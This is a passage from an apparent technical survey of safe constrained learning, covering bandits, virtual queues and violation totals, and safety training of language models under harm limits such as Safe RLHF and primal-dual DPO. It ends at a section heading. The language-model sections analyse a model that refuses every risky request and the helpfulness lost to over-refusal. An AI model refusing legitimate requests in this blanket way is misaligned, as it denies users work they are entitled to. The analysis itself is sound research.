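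Rewards stay the same from round to round in both pairs, so the lower bound also covers ordinary bandit problems with fixed rewards. This narrows the gap that Pacchiano and colleagues left between their bounds. Even without an adversary, the part of the regret that grows with √T must also grow with 1/ρ.

The new upper bound is consistent with their own lower bound, which is proportional to 1/d² for a given baseline reward, even though 1/d² can be larger than 1/(dρ). With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, for example, 1/d² is 10,000 and 1/(dρ) is 1,000. A lower bound of this kind only has to hold for some hard problem with the given starting margin, and in their hard problem no action is safer than the baseline. In the earlier example with a slack of 0.02, the baseline's cost was 0.48 and no other action cost less, so d equals ρ and 1/(dρ) equals 1/d².

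### One-time and permanent costs

A thin starting margin therefore causes a one-time loss if a much safer policy exists and the learner has time to find it. If the run in the main example lasts 100 million rounds instead of one million, the bound without a search grows from 100,000 to a million. With a search, it grows from 11,000 to 101,000, and the search still accounts for only 1,000 of that total.

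A small ρ permanently raises the bound because it enlarges the term that keeps growing. The average loss per round still falls over time, but once the search no longer matters, the bound stays ten times as high with ρ = 0.01 as with ρ = 0.1.

The search happens only once, but it can still take up too much of a particular run. The search term is the larger of the two whenever the number of rounds, T, is below 1/d², which is 10,000 for d = 0.01. With d = 0.00001 and ρ = 0.1, the search could take a million rounds, so a learner with a million rounds might never finish it.

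Drugs A and C from the first section both have a starting margin of 0.02, but ρ is 0.25 for drug A and 0.03 for drug C. For 10,000 patients, the bound without a search is 5,000 for both. With a search, it falls to 600 for drug A and stays at 5,000 for drug C, because no dose of drug C is much safer than the one doctors already use.

Even for drug A the search might be a mistake, because it ignores how well the safer policy works. It would replace the standard dose, which helps 40 patients in 100, with something closer to the low dose, which helps 10. Suppose the best lottery might exceed the limit by 0.01. Doctors could offset this by giving a third of patients the standard dose instead of the lottery. That would lower each of those patients' chance of being helped by 0.02, or about 0.007 averaged over all patients. With the low dose, they would need to switch only 4 percent of patients,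 but each one's chance would fall by 0.32, or about 0.012 averaged over all patients. The search improves the bound because the bound allows for a baseline that earns nothing, but the standard dose is much better than that. Searching makes most sense when the current baseline is barely safe and mediocre.

### What the result depends on

As in the bandit problems of the last section, the learner has to start with a policy that it knows to be safe. Stradi and colleagues credit *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) with showing that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can stay safe in every round and also keep regret growing more slowly than T. They consider it realistic to assume a known safe policy because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no limit. For self-driving cars, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026),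 in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a conservative rule-based controller with strict speed limits.

The learner also needs an upper bound on the baseline's cost. Li and colleagues show that the learner can first measure this cost without violating the limit, but confirming a slack of d takes on the order of 1/d² episodes. For d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is ten times as long as the search. If the learner knows no safe policy at all, the available methods violate the limit while searching for one.

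Another condition is that the limit applies to the expected cost of a policy drawn at random, not to each policy's own cost, because the first candidates may be far over the limit.

The search also assumes that costs and transition probabilities stay fixed. If they changed, a policy the learner had found safe might become unsafe, and the learner would not notice changes in the costs or transition probabilities of actions it had stopped taking. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) studies limits that move, and points out that a large, abrupt change can make safety impossible to guarantee. If the constraint function changes by at most δ per round, the paper's simplest algorithm avoids all violations by solving the previous round's problem with the limit tightened by δ. When the rewards stay fixed, the bound on its average regret per round is of order √δ, or 0.01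 for δ = 0.0001.

Hamoud and colleagues assume that the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, including its values for decisions the learner didn't make. The learner therefore doesn't need to explore, and it can start exactly on the limit, although some decision with a fixed amount of slack must exist in every round. In Zuo and Stradi's problem, the learner sees only the constraint values for the decisions it made.

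The algorithm has to observe those costs. If it observed none, its estimates would never improve, and the learner in the example could never safely run an untested policy in more than 2 percent of rounds. Incomplete records are more dangerous, because the algorithm would treat them as accurate. If a third of harmful events went unrecorded, an action that causes harm 60 percent of the time would appear to do so only 40 percent of the time. With a limit of 0.5, the algorithm could choose this action as its new baseline and estimate its slack at nearly 0.1, even though the action is actually 0.1 over the limit.

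## When small or temporary violations are allowed

The learners in the last two sections had to stay within the limit in every round, so they needed a known baseline, and a thin margin multiplied their regret. Many limits are less strict. A sensor network, for example, can use a little too much power today if it uses less tomorrow. A learner that is allowed to exceed the limit sometimes doesn't need a baseline, and the margin matters much less. The relaxed sample bounds already showed this for learners with a simulator. It is also true for learners that take real actions, although the guarantee depends on how violations are counted.

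### Adding up violations

Cumulative violation is the total excess over the limit during a run. The two totals that Yu and colleagues keep are

ordinary total = Σ (c(x_t) − τ)

hard total = Σ max(0, c(x_t) − τ)

Safe rounds reduce the ordinary total but not the hard one. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, point out that under the ordinary total a learner can "bank" safety in cautious rounds to offset later aggressive ones. They apply the hard total to regret too, so a round in which an unsafe action earns more than the best safe behavior doesn't offset a poor round.

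*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard in between. The ordinary total has to be zero or less after every round, so only slack from earlier rounds can offset a violation. The trial in the first section that gave 100 patients overly toxic doses before 100 milder ones would fail this standard, but would meet it if the order were reversed.

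### A queue that sets the price

Many algorithms track the ordinary total with a virtual queue, a running tally Q that never goes below zero:

new Q = max(0, old Q + c(x_t) − τ)

The queue Q grows when a round exceeds the limit and shrinks when a round has slack. In each round, the learner picks the behavior with the highest r(x) − (Q/V)c(x), where V is a number the designer chooses. Q/V therefore acts as the multiplier λ, and updating the queue is equivalent to updating λ as in the section on multipliers, with a step size of 1/V. The ordinary total can't exceed Q, because the update discards only the slack left over once the queue reaches zero.

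Suppose the limit is 0.5, the valuable action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.52, and the safe action has a reward of 0.5 and a slack of ρ. The learner takes the valuable action until the price reaches 0.5/(ρ + 0.02). With V = 1,000, this is what happens:

| Slack of safe action (ρ) | Price at which the learner switches | Violation by then | Rounds until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
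| 0.03 | 10 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, the learner then takes the safe action about once every ten rounds, and the ordinary total stays near 2,500. The hard total keeps growing because each of the other nine rounds exceeds the limit by 0.02, and it reaches about 18,000 after a million rounds.

A short argument shows how slack limits the queue in general. Let x̄ be a behavior with slack ρ, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ignore estimation errors. The learner's choice x_t scores at least as well as x̄, which means that

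Q(c(x_t) − τ) ≤ V − ρQ

When Q is above V/ρ, the right side is negative, so the learner must be choosing something below the limit and the queue shrinks. Q therefore never gets much above V/ρ. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2017) and *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017) both use a strictly feasible behavior in this way. The second paper's algorithm, mentioned in the first section, has regret of order √T and violation of order √T/ρ.

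Comparing x_t with the best safe behavior instead of x̄ gives

V × regret + Q²/2 ≤ T/2

if costs are never more than 1 away from the limit. With V = √T, regret is at most √T/2, however little slack there is. The inequality also limits the violation when there is no slack at all. A learner that breaks the limit may earn more than the best safe behavior, so its regret can be negative, but it can't be below −T. Q is then at most about √(2VT), which grows like T^(3/4). For a million rounds that is about 45,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

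### Paying back the violation

Liu and colleagues' algorithm goes further and brings the ordinary total back to zero. In their main setting, a patient or customer arrives in each round, and the learner sees the cost of every option before choosing. It must learn the rewards, which are linear in n known features, and it estimates them optimistically. Each of the m limits has its own queue.

The pessimistic part is a tightening term, proportional to 1/√t in round t, which the algorithm adds to every queue. A queue now grows even when costs are exactly at the limit, so the learner has to aim below it. The ordinary total is at most the queue minus all the tightening added so far. Liu and colleagues set V in proportion to ρ√t. The queue can reach about V/ρ, so it grows like √t at a rate that doesn't depend on the slack. The accumulated tightening grows slightly faster, so after a start-up period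 the expected ordinary total stays at or below zero.

The slack then reappears in the regret, because tightening by a given amount can reduce the reward by up to 1/ρ times as much. Regret after t rounds is of order

(m^0.75/ρ + n)√t

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with t. The 2017 algorithm had the factor 1/ρ in its violation, and this one has it in its regret.

The start-up period also depends on slack. The proof requires the tightening to be at most half the slack, as does *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2023), a later paper with the same main title as the 2017 one. With one limit, Liu and colleagues' algorithm meets this condition after 600 rounds if ρ is 0.20 and after 60,000 if ρ is 0.02. Offsetting the violation from those early rounds takes longer. With the theorem's constants, the guarantee of zero violation starts after about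 3 million rounds for ρ = 0.20 and 6 billion for ρ = 0.02.

These constants are probably very pessimistic. In a test based on hospital data, the algorithm assigned patients to six wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In the run that Liu and colleagues show, the violations were gone after 32 to 54 patients, depending on the type of limit. They also compared their algorithm with that of Pacchiano and colleagues on the latter's four-action problem, with a limit of 0.5. Both algorithms stayed within the limit, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm had much lower regret. But the best action in that problem has a cost of only 0.2, so the test mainly measures how much regret comes from unnecessary caution.

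The algorithm doesn't need a known safe action, but it does need a value for ρ.

### Optimism about safety

Another approach needs neither the baseline nor the slack. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) considers every action that is safe under at least one plausible estimate of the costs, and picks the one with the highest plausible reward. In the original two-action example, the valuable action cost exactly 0.5, which was the limit. A pessimistic learner had to keep mixing in the safe action because it couldn't rule out a cost of 0.501. An optimistic learner takes the valuable action every time and loses no reward. If the true cost were 0.501, the optimistic learner would exceed the limit by 0.001 per round until it had enough data to detect the violation.

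The excess in each round is at most about the margin of error for the chosen action, and these margins add up to about n√T over a run of a linear bandit problem. Regret and the hard violation total are therefore both of order n√T, up to logarithmic factors. Gangrade and Saligrama list this bound as independent of the particular problem. It requires only that some action meets the limits. Bounds for methods that never violate the limit have an extra factor that grows as the baseline's slack shrinks, as described in the section on safe exploration.

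No method can make both total lost reward and total violation grow more slowly than √T on every problem. Chen and colleagues show this with an example in which the learner chooses a setting x between 0 and 1. The reward is x, the cost is ax, and the limit is 0.25, but the learner doesn't know whether a is 0.4995 or 0.5005. The best safe setting is about 0.5005 in the first case and 0.4995 in the second. If the learner keeps choosing 0.5, it loses about 0.0005 in reward per round in the first case and exceeds the limit by 0.00025 per round in the second. With typical noise, it takes about a million rounds to tell the two cases apart, and by then the learner has lost about 500 in reward or built up a violation of 250.

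The learner can choose whether to accept more regret or more violation. When linear constraints define the permitted actions, and under a mild technical condition, the optimistic method's regret grows only like log²T, while its violation grows like √T. Chen and colleagues compared it with a pessimistic method on a two-dimensional problem, averaging 30 runs of 10,000 rounds. The pessimistic method never broke the limit but lost more than 7,000 in reward, out of a possible 20,000, even though its baseline had a comfortable slack of 0.5. The optimistic method had almost no regret and a total violation of about 800, or 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5.

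Optimism about costs requires a lot of computation. With n dimensions and m unknown limits, a simplified version solves (2n)^(m+1) optimization problems per round, which is 160,000 for ten dimensions and three limits. Gangrade and Saligrama replace this search with random guesses about the rewards and costs, and the number of guesses is proportional to log T. Their method solves an ordinary constrained problem for each guess and uses the solution with the highest value. The bounds on regret and violation rise to n^1.5 × √T but still don't depend on slack.

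### Replacing the drain in the queue

Queues can also stay bounded without slack if the algorithm shrinks them directly. *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) subtracts a fixed fraction of the queue in every round and calls this fraction a "virtual Slater constant". The limit on the queue's length then depends on this fraction, which the designer chooses, instead of the real slack.

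When the algorithm subtracts from the queue, it may stop counting real violation. Yu and colleagues subtract an amount that adapts to the queue's history, so the true violation is the final queue plus everything subtracted. They prove that both parts stay small. Regret is of order √T and the ordinary violation total is of order √T log T, and neither depends on slack. After each round, their learner receives the complete reward and cost functions, including the results of decisions it didn't make.

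In more complex problems, guarantees are weaker when the learner sees only the results of its own actions. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) studies constrained MDPs with H steps per episode. Regret and ordinary violation are both at most about √T times the highest multiplier reached during the run. With enough slack, the multiplier stays below a level proportional to 1/ρ² without a cap, and the algorithm doesn't need to know ρ. For cases with too little slack, the algorithm caps the multiplier at T^(1/4), and both bounds become √T × T^(1/4) = T^(3/4).

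The "enough slack" condition is hard to meet. With one limit and one step per episode, the better bound requires at least 157 million episodes even if ρ is 1, its largest possible value, and more than 10^16 if ρ is 0.1. The T^(3/4) bound therefore applies to most realistic runs.

Slack matters even more if the limits can change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm then guarantees only a fraction of the best reward, on the order of ρ/(ρ + H), or about 9 percent for ρ = 0.1 and H = 1. Stradi and colleagues recover the earlier bounds by comparing the learner with a weaker benchmark, the best policy that meets the limit in every episode.

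In *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts via Regression*, Sarkar and Sinha (2026) reduce a constrained bandit problem to one without constraints. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a patient's history, which an adversary may choose. A prediction model estimates rewards and costs, and the learner runs a standard bandit algorithm on the estimated reward minus the estimated cost times its current weight. If the model's total squared error is at most U, regret and ordinary violation are both of order T^(3/4)U^(1/4) without any slack, ignoring dependence on the number of actions.

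If there is slack ρ, the same algorithm has a second guarantee that the running violation total, averaged over the rounds, is of order √(TU)/ρ. The bound for Guo and Liu's 2024 method had 1/ρ² instead of 1/ρ, but it also covered regret. With a million rounds and U = 10, the slack-free bound is about 56,000. The second bound is 32,000 for ρ = 0.1 but 316,000 for ρ = 0.01, so it helps only when the slack is fairly large. It also doesn't improve the regret, and the total at the end of the run could be well above the average.

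Sarkar and Sinha reduce both bounds to about √(TU) without slack if the benchmark may use only actions that never exceed the limit, even by chance. This is a weak benchmark for many problems. If the cost is 1 when a patient is harmed and 0 otherwise, no dose with any risk of harm would qualify.

### When a soft limit is acceptable

A violation of order √T means about 1,000 units over a million rounds, leaving out constants. If a sensor network may use 0.5 watt-hours per round, its budget for the run is 500,000 watt-hours, and an extra 1,000 exceeds it by 0.2 percent. This percentage falls in longer runs. If the limit is instead on the probability of a serious injury per round, the same bound allows about 1,000 more injuries than the limit does, and this number grows with T even as the average excess per round shrinks.

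The total is also the same for a million rounds that are 0.001 over the limit and 1,000 rounds that are 1 over. The difference matters little for energy use, but it matters for a chemical reactor that explodes if the pressure gets too high, because staying under the limit in later rounds can't make up for one large excess.

Chen and colleagues give two arguments for soft limits. First, harm often rises smoothly, so a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has almost the same effect on a patient, and engineers build in wide safety factors. Second, the limits apply to averages, so even permitted actions sometimes cause harm by chance. Both arguments support allowing small excesses, and the optimistic method keeps most excesses small. The total violation grows like log²T if only the part of each violation above a fixed tolerance counts. Neither argument justifies exceeding a limit when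 doing so causes sudden or irreversible harm.

Where harm rises smoothly, the multiplier λ is the reward lost for each unit of violation prevented. A learner that expects an ordinary total violation of 1,000 over a million rounds can cancel it by aiming 0.001 lower in every round, if there is enough slack. This reduces total reward by about 1,000λ. For drug A, λ is 1, so preventing 1,000 extra cases of harm would mean about 1,000 fewer successful treatments. If λ were 25, it would mean about 25,000 fewer. The soft limit makes sense if the extra successful treatments are worth more than the extra harm.

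### Harm that an average hides

A limit that holds on average can still leave some people with most of the harm, and the ordinary total can hide this. In the queue example with a slack of 0.18, all of the first 125,000 rounds exceeded the limit. If each round were a patient, the early patients would have taken the extra risk, and later ones would have benefited from what the learner learned.

The hard total can also fail to reflect a high rate of harm in a small group when the cost in each round is an average over everyone who might arrive. Suppose a treatment rule harms 25 percent of patients in the majority but 75 percent of those in a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The average is exactly 0.30, so under a limit of 0.30 both totals are zero, however long the trial runs.

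A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but it can shrink the Slater margin, ρ. Suppose the most cautious rule available harms 5 percent of the majority and 28 percent of the minority. Its average harm is 7.3 percent, so a limit of 0.30 on the average leaves a slack of 0.227. If the same limit applies to each group, ρ is only 0.02 because the minority's harm is 0.28.

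## Training a language model under a harm limit

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, so developers can treat the whole model as one behavior and write safety training as a problem with a limit:

maximize E[r] − β × D(model, reference model) subject to E[c] ≤ τ

Here r scores how helpful a response is, c scores how harmful it is, and E is the average over prompts and the model's responses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. The penalty keeps the text fluent and stops training from exploiting errors in the helpfulness score.

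Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to train a language model under a harm limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a scoring model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to get high scores. Safe RLHF fits separate scoring models for helpfulness and harm, and uses a primal-dual method to adjust the weight λ on the harm limit during training.

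### A model that refuses everything risky

Slater's condition requires at least one model with slack. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, suggest a model that refuses to answer harmful questions, although it would be less helpful. Suppose c is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, including a refusal. A model that refuses every risky request then has zero expected harm and a slack of τ. This is the largest possible slack, so the Slater margin ρ equals τ.

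The condition therefore holds for every limit above zero, but a strict limit leaves very little slack. With a limit of 0.01 percent, the slack ρ is 0.0001. Many risky-looking requests are legitimate, so the refusing model might score 0.2 lower on helpfulness than the best safe model. The general bound on the multiplier is this gap divided by the slack, or 2,000 in this case.

The divergence penalty can raise the bound further. On prompts where the reference model refuses only once in 100 times, a model that always refuses has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, so its penalty is 4.6β. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, allow for the worst case and bound the price by

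(2/ρ) × (R + β log(1/p_min))

where R is the largest possible reward and p_min is the lowest probability that the reference model gives to any response. These probabilities can be tiny. A response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of 10 percent, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the logarithm in the formula is then 230. With R = 1, β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001, the bound is 480,000.

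### Tilting the reference model

The actual price can be far lower, because the divergence penalty gives the best model a simple form. At a fixed price λ, each response y has a net score s(y) = r(y) − λc(y). For one prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives this response and q(y) the probability that the new model gives it. Training maximizes

Σ q(y)s(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

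where the second sum is the divergence D(q, p). Now define another model, q*, by

q*(y) = p(y) × e^(s(y)/β) / Z

The number Z is the sum of p(y)e^(s(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of s(y), the objective becomes

β log Z − β D(q, q*)

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so q* is the best model for this penalty on harm. It is a tilted version of the reference model, with probability shifted from responses with low net scores to those with high ones.

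Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this result to replace the search over all possible models with a search for one number. The right price minimizes

g(λ) = λτ + β × (average of log Z over prompts)

which is called the dual problem. At any price, g is at least as high as the best value available within the limit, and at the right price the two are equal. The slope of g is τ minus the expected harm of the tilted model. Its curvature is the average variance of the harm score divided by β, which can't be negative, so raising λ never increases expected harm. A computer can therefore find the right price by repeatedly halving an interval, moving up when the tilted model is over the limit and down when it is under.

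The search for the penalty weight on harm needs no training, because it can reweight a fixed set of responses from the reference model. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) used the same idea to find the weight before training the model with it.

### Why the price rises slowly here

Suppose all responses are equally helpful and a share p0 of the reference model's responses are harmful, at the same rate on every prompt. Tilting multiplies the odds of a harmful response, p0/(1 − p0), by e^(−λ/β). The limit requires these odds to fall to τ/(1 − τ). Writing logit(p) for the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), the price is

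λ = β[logit(p0) − logit(τ)]

The table gives the results for p0 = 2 percent.

| Limit (τ) | 1/slack of refusing model | λ/β | Divergence from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.01 | 0.016 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 5.32 | 0.020 |

Making the limit τ 100 times stricter multiplies 1/slack by 100 but raises the price only from 0.70β to 5.32β. The price grows with the logarithm of 1/τ because each increase of about 2.3β makes harmful responses roughly ten times rarer.

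The general bound on the Lagrange multiplier for the harm limit leads to the same conclusion. Its numerator is the difference in penalized score between the best safe model and a model that is never harmful. At a limit of 0.01 percent, the two models are almost identical, and their scores differ by only 0.00063β. Dividing by the slack of 0.0001 gives an upper bound of 6.3β, close to the true multiplier. At a limit of zero, no finite multiplier works, because tilting always leaves harmful responses some probability.

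If the harmful response is also more helpful, or the alternative is not completely harmless, the formula for two responses becomes

λ = (reward gap + β[logit(p0) − logit(q)]) / harm gap

where the gaps are the differences in reward and harm between the two responses, and q is the share of harmful responses that brings average harm to the limit. With a reward gap of 0.5, a harm gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the price is 0.57 at a limit of 1 percent and 1.03 at 0.01 percent.

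In the two-action example from earlier sections, the price grew as 1/d because the harm gap was only d. Here, a refusal removes all the harm from a response, however strict the limit is. If the best alternative to a harmful response were only 0.02 less harmful, the same change in shares would have a price 50 times as high.

The penalty needed to meet a harm limit also depends on how the harm is spread across prompts. Suppose the reference model is harmless on 98 percent of prompts but gives a harmful response 99 percent of the time on the other 2 percent. Its overall rate of harm is still about 2 percent, but the required penalty rises to 4.6β for a limit of 1 percent and 9.9β for a limit of 0.01 percent, because tilting has to overcome a strong tendency toward harm on a few prompts instead of a weak one on all of them.

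### Choosing among 20 responses

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, their main method generates 20 responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc. They tested it on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using scoring models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harm.

To find λ, the researchers generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They resampled this data 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and used a value of λ near the top of the resulting range as a precaution. The table shows the results for Llama at different harm limits. The harm scores have no natural unit, and lower scores are safer.

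| Limit (τ) | Price (λ) | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | – |

The price is zero at the first limit because the model already meets it. It then rises gradually until it jumps tenfold between the limits of −4.25 and −4.50. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the jump to the edge of what is feasible for this model. With only 20 responses per prompt, the average harm score can't go below the average for the safest response to each prompt. Near that floor, the remaining choices are probably between responses with almost equal harm scores, which makes the harm gap in the formula above small and the price high.

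On 1,024 test prompts, the method gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among those that don't retrain the model, according to separate scoring models. Safe RLHF, which does retrain it, did better. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, its ratings for this method hardly changed with λ, even when λ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate the two qualities well, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that a response with a better harm score is not always one that others would consider safer.

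### A slack certificate from data

A developer who trains on a fixed set of human comparisons doesn't know in advance whether any model meets the limit with slack to spare. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show how to check this from the data. They require a minimum value for a second score, such as the welfare of a protected group. For a harm limit, their certificate would be

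certified slack = τ − estimated harm of the model that looks safest − margin of error

If the harm limit minus the model's estimated harm and the margin of error is positive, Slater's condition holds with at least that much slack, with high probability. For example, if the limit is 0.05 and the model that looks safest has an estimated harm of 0.02, a margin of error of 0.01 gives a certified slack of 0.02. With a margin of error of 0.04, the result is −0.01, which certifies nothing, although the true slack may well be 0.03.

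The certified slack also puts an upper bound on the cost of staying safe. A cautious version of the method tightens the limit by the margin of error, e, and stops without returning a model if even the model that looks safest has no slack under the tightened limit. A Slater margin of more than 2e is enough to prevent this.

An error of e in the harm score can cause a loss of up to 2e times the ceiling on the weight given to harm, while the same error in the helpfulness score causes a loss of at most e²/(2β). With e = 0.01, β = 0.1 and a ceiling of 20, the maximum losses are 0.4 and 0.0005. When the ceiling is high, a developer with a limited budget for human judgments should therefore spend most of it on measuring harm.

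Latham and Moharrami tested a simpler version of the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 74,000 training and 7,000 test comparisons. They reversed the roles of the scores, so the algorithm maximized safety while keeping helpfulness above a minimum. The policy only had to choose between the two responses in each comparison. They set the minimum 70 percent of the way from the reference policy's average helpfulness to the highest average available. The reference policy was therefore 0.24 below the minimum, and the slack between the minimum and the highest average was about 0.10. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data, and the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60.

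This test did not use the certificate, and the basic version would probably have failed. That version's margin of error includes a factor of about e^(2B), where B bounds the size of the scoring model's weights. The fitted weights had a size of about 116, so this factor would be more than 10¹⁰⁰.

### A tuned ceiling

Du and colleagues adjust the penalty weight on harm during training and also need to cap it. Their theorem assumes that the developer knows an upper bound on the refusing model's disadvantage divided by its slack. In practice, they tune this bound, and in their experiments they capped the weight at 10. A very high cap would weaken the theorem's guarantee, because errors in the harm data reduce the guaranteed score in proportion to the assumed bound.

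The method of Du and colleagues builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate scoring model. DPO uses the tilting formula in reverse, inferring how good a response is from how much more likely training has made it. Du and colleagues first train one model on helpfulness comparisons, then use its probabilities in place of helpfulness scores while training a second model on harm comparisons. They therefore train two models, while Safe RLHF trains three.

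They trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Some versions kept λ fixed at a value from 1 to 4, and another version started at 2 and adjusted it over 20 training steps. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, their versions scored better than every other method they compared. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the model from Safe RLHF did better. They also varied the limit for the version that adjusts λ:

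| Limit (τ) | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |

Tighter limits made the model safer and less helpful, as expected. In theory, helpfulness should fall faster as the limit tightens, but the results show the opposite. Tightening the limit by 0.005, from 1.5 to 1.495, lowered helpfulness by 5.7, while tightening it by another 0.095 lowered helpfulness by only 2.4. A different model produced these harmlessness scores, so they are not a strict test of the theory, but the results suggest that the short training runs ended far from the best policy. The results are also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, in which adjusting λ improved on keeping it fixed at 2. Elsewhere in the same work, the version with λ fixed at 3 has a harmlessness score of 10.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.1,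 so it beats the adjusted version on both measures at three of the four limits.

### Keeping the final model stable

Du and colleagues' guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all those produced during training, but a company normally deploys the last one. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for the last model. Their "optimistic" method reduces the oscillation of standard primal-dual training by adjusting the penalty weight based on a forecast of the next excess over the harm limit. The forecast is twice the latest excess minus the previous one, so the weight rises more slowly once the excess starts to shrink.

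The effect appears in an example with two possible responses. The risky one has a reward of 1 and the limit caps its probability at 0.3, while the safe one has a reward of 0. The reference model already uses the risky response 30 percent of the time, so it is already the best model. The two responses differ by 1 in both reward and harm, so the correct penalty per unit of harm is 1. With the same step sizes, standard training kept oscillating, while the optimistic method settled on the right answer.

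In theory, if the model can represent any set of probabilities, each update of the optimistic method shrinks the distance from the best model and the right penalty for harm by at least a constant factor. For a neural network, the method only gets within a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. The optimistic method met the safety limit and scored higher than standard training on both helpfulness and safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that make standard training unstable, so the experiment doesn't show whether the optimistic method helps when developers tune standard training carefully.

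### What the guarantees leave out

The logarithmic formula assumes that c measures harm correctly. Suppose 2 percent of the reference model's responses are harmful and the scoring model gives one in 100 of those a harm score of zero. Tilting doesn't make these missed responses any rarer, so about 0.02 percent of responses remain harmful however strong the tilt. With a limit of 0.01 percent, the true rate of harm would be twice the limit, while the measured rate could be close to zero.

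*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes such errors in scoring models that learn from comparisons. These models can flag a safe response because it contains a sensitive word, and miss a harmful one that avoids such words. They can also score a safe response as unsafe only because it is slightly more harmful than another safe response.

Comparisons alone can't determine the level of the limit. If two responses to a prompt have harm scores of 1 and 3, adding 100 to both scores doesn't change how the responses compare, but both then exceed a limit of 5. Latham and Moharrami point out that the developer must set the limit on the same calibrated scale as the scores or define it relative to the reference model. People can also judge directly whether a response is safe. Du and colleagues include such judgments in the version of their algorithm that they analyze, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe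 Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes them too.

The four methods detailed above limit average harm over prompts, so very safe responses, which have negative harm scores, can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its experiments, training with an average limit did little for models that already met the limit but still gave many unsafe responses. Training aimed at each unsafe response reduced their number.

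A separate limit for every training example would prevent this kind of compensation, but there may be no model that meets all of them. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) therefore lets individual limits loosen, with a penalty for doing so. This ensures that a solution always exists, and the theory no longer needs Slater's condition. Even limits on every training example wouldn't guarantee safety on new kinds of prompts.

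Real models also can't follow the tilting formula exactly. Calculating Z is easy for 20 candidate responses, but a language model can produce far too many texts to list. Chittepu and colleagues note the same problem in methods that apply the harm penalty while the model is writing. The exact probability of the next token depends on every possible way to finish the response, so these methods approximate it, and the guarantee about expected harm no longer applies.

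A harm limit alone does not restrict refusals. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that respond to images and text under two limits, one on harmful help and one on refusals of benign prompts, each with its own multiplier. A model that refuses everything meets the harm limit with slack but breaks the refusal limit, so it no longer satisfies Slater's condition. Only a model that can tell most harmful requests from benign ones has slack on both limits.

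## Refusal when harmful and legitimate requests overlap

In biology and cybersecurity, legitimate and harmful requests can be identical, and a model that sees only the request can't treat them differently. When limits apply to both harmful help and refusals, the remaining margin depends on how much the two kinds of request overlap.

### A threshold on a risk score

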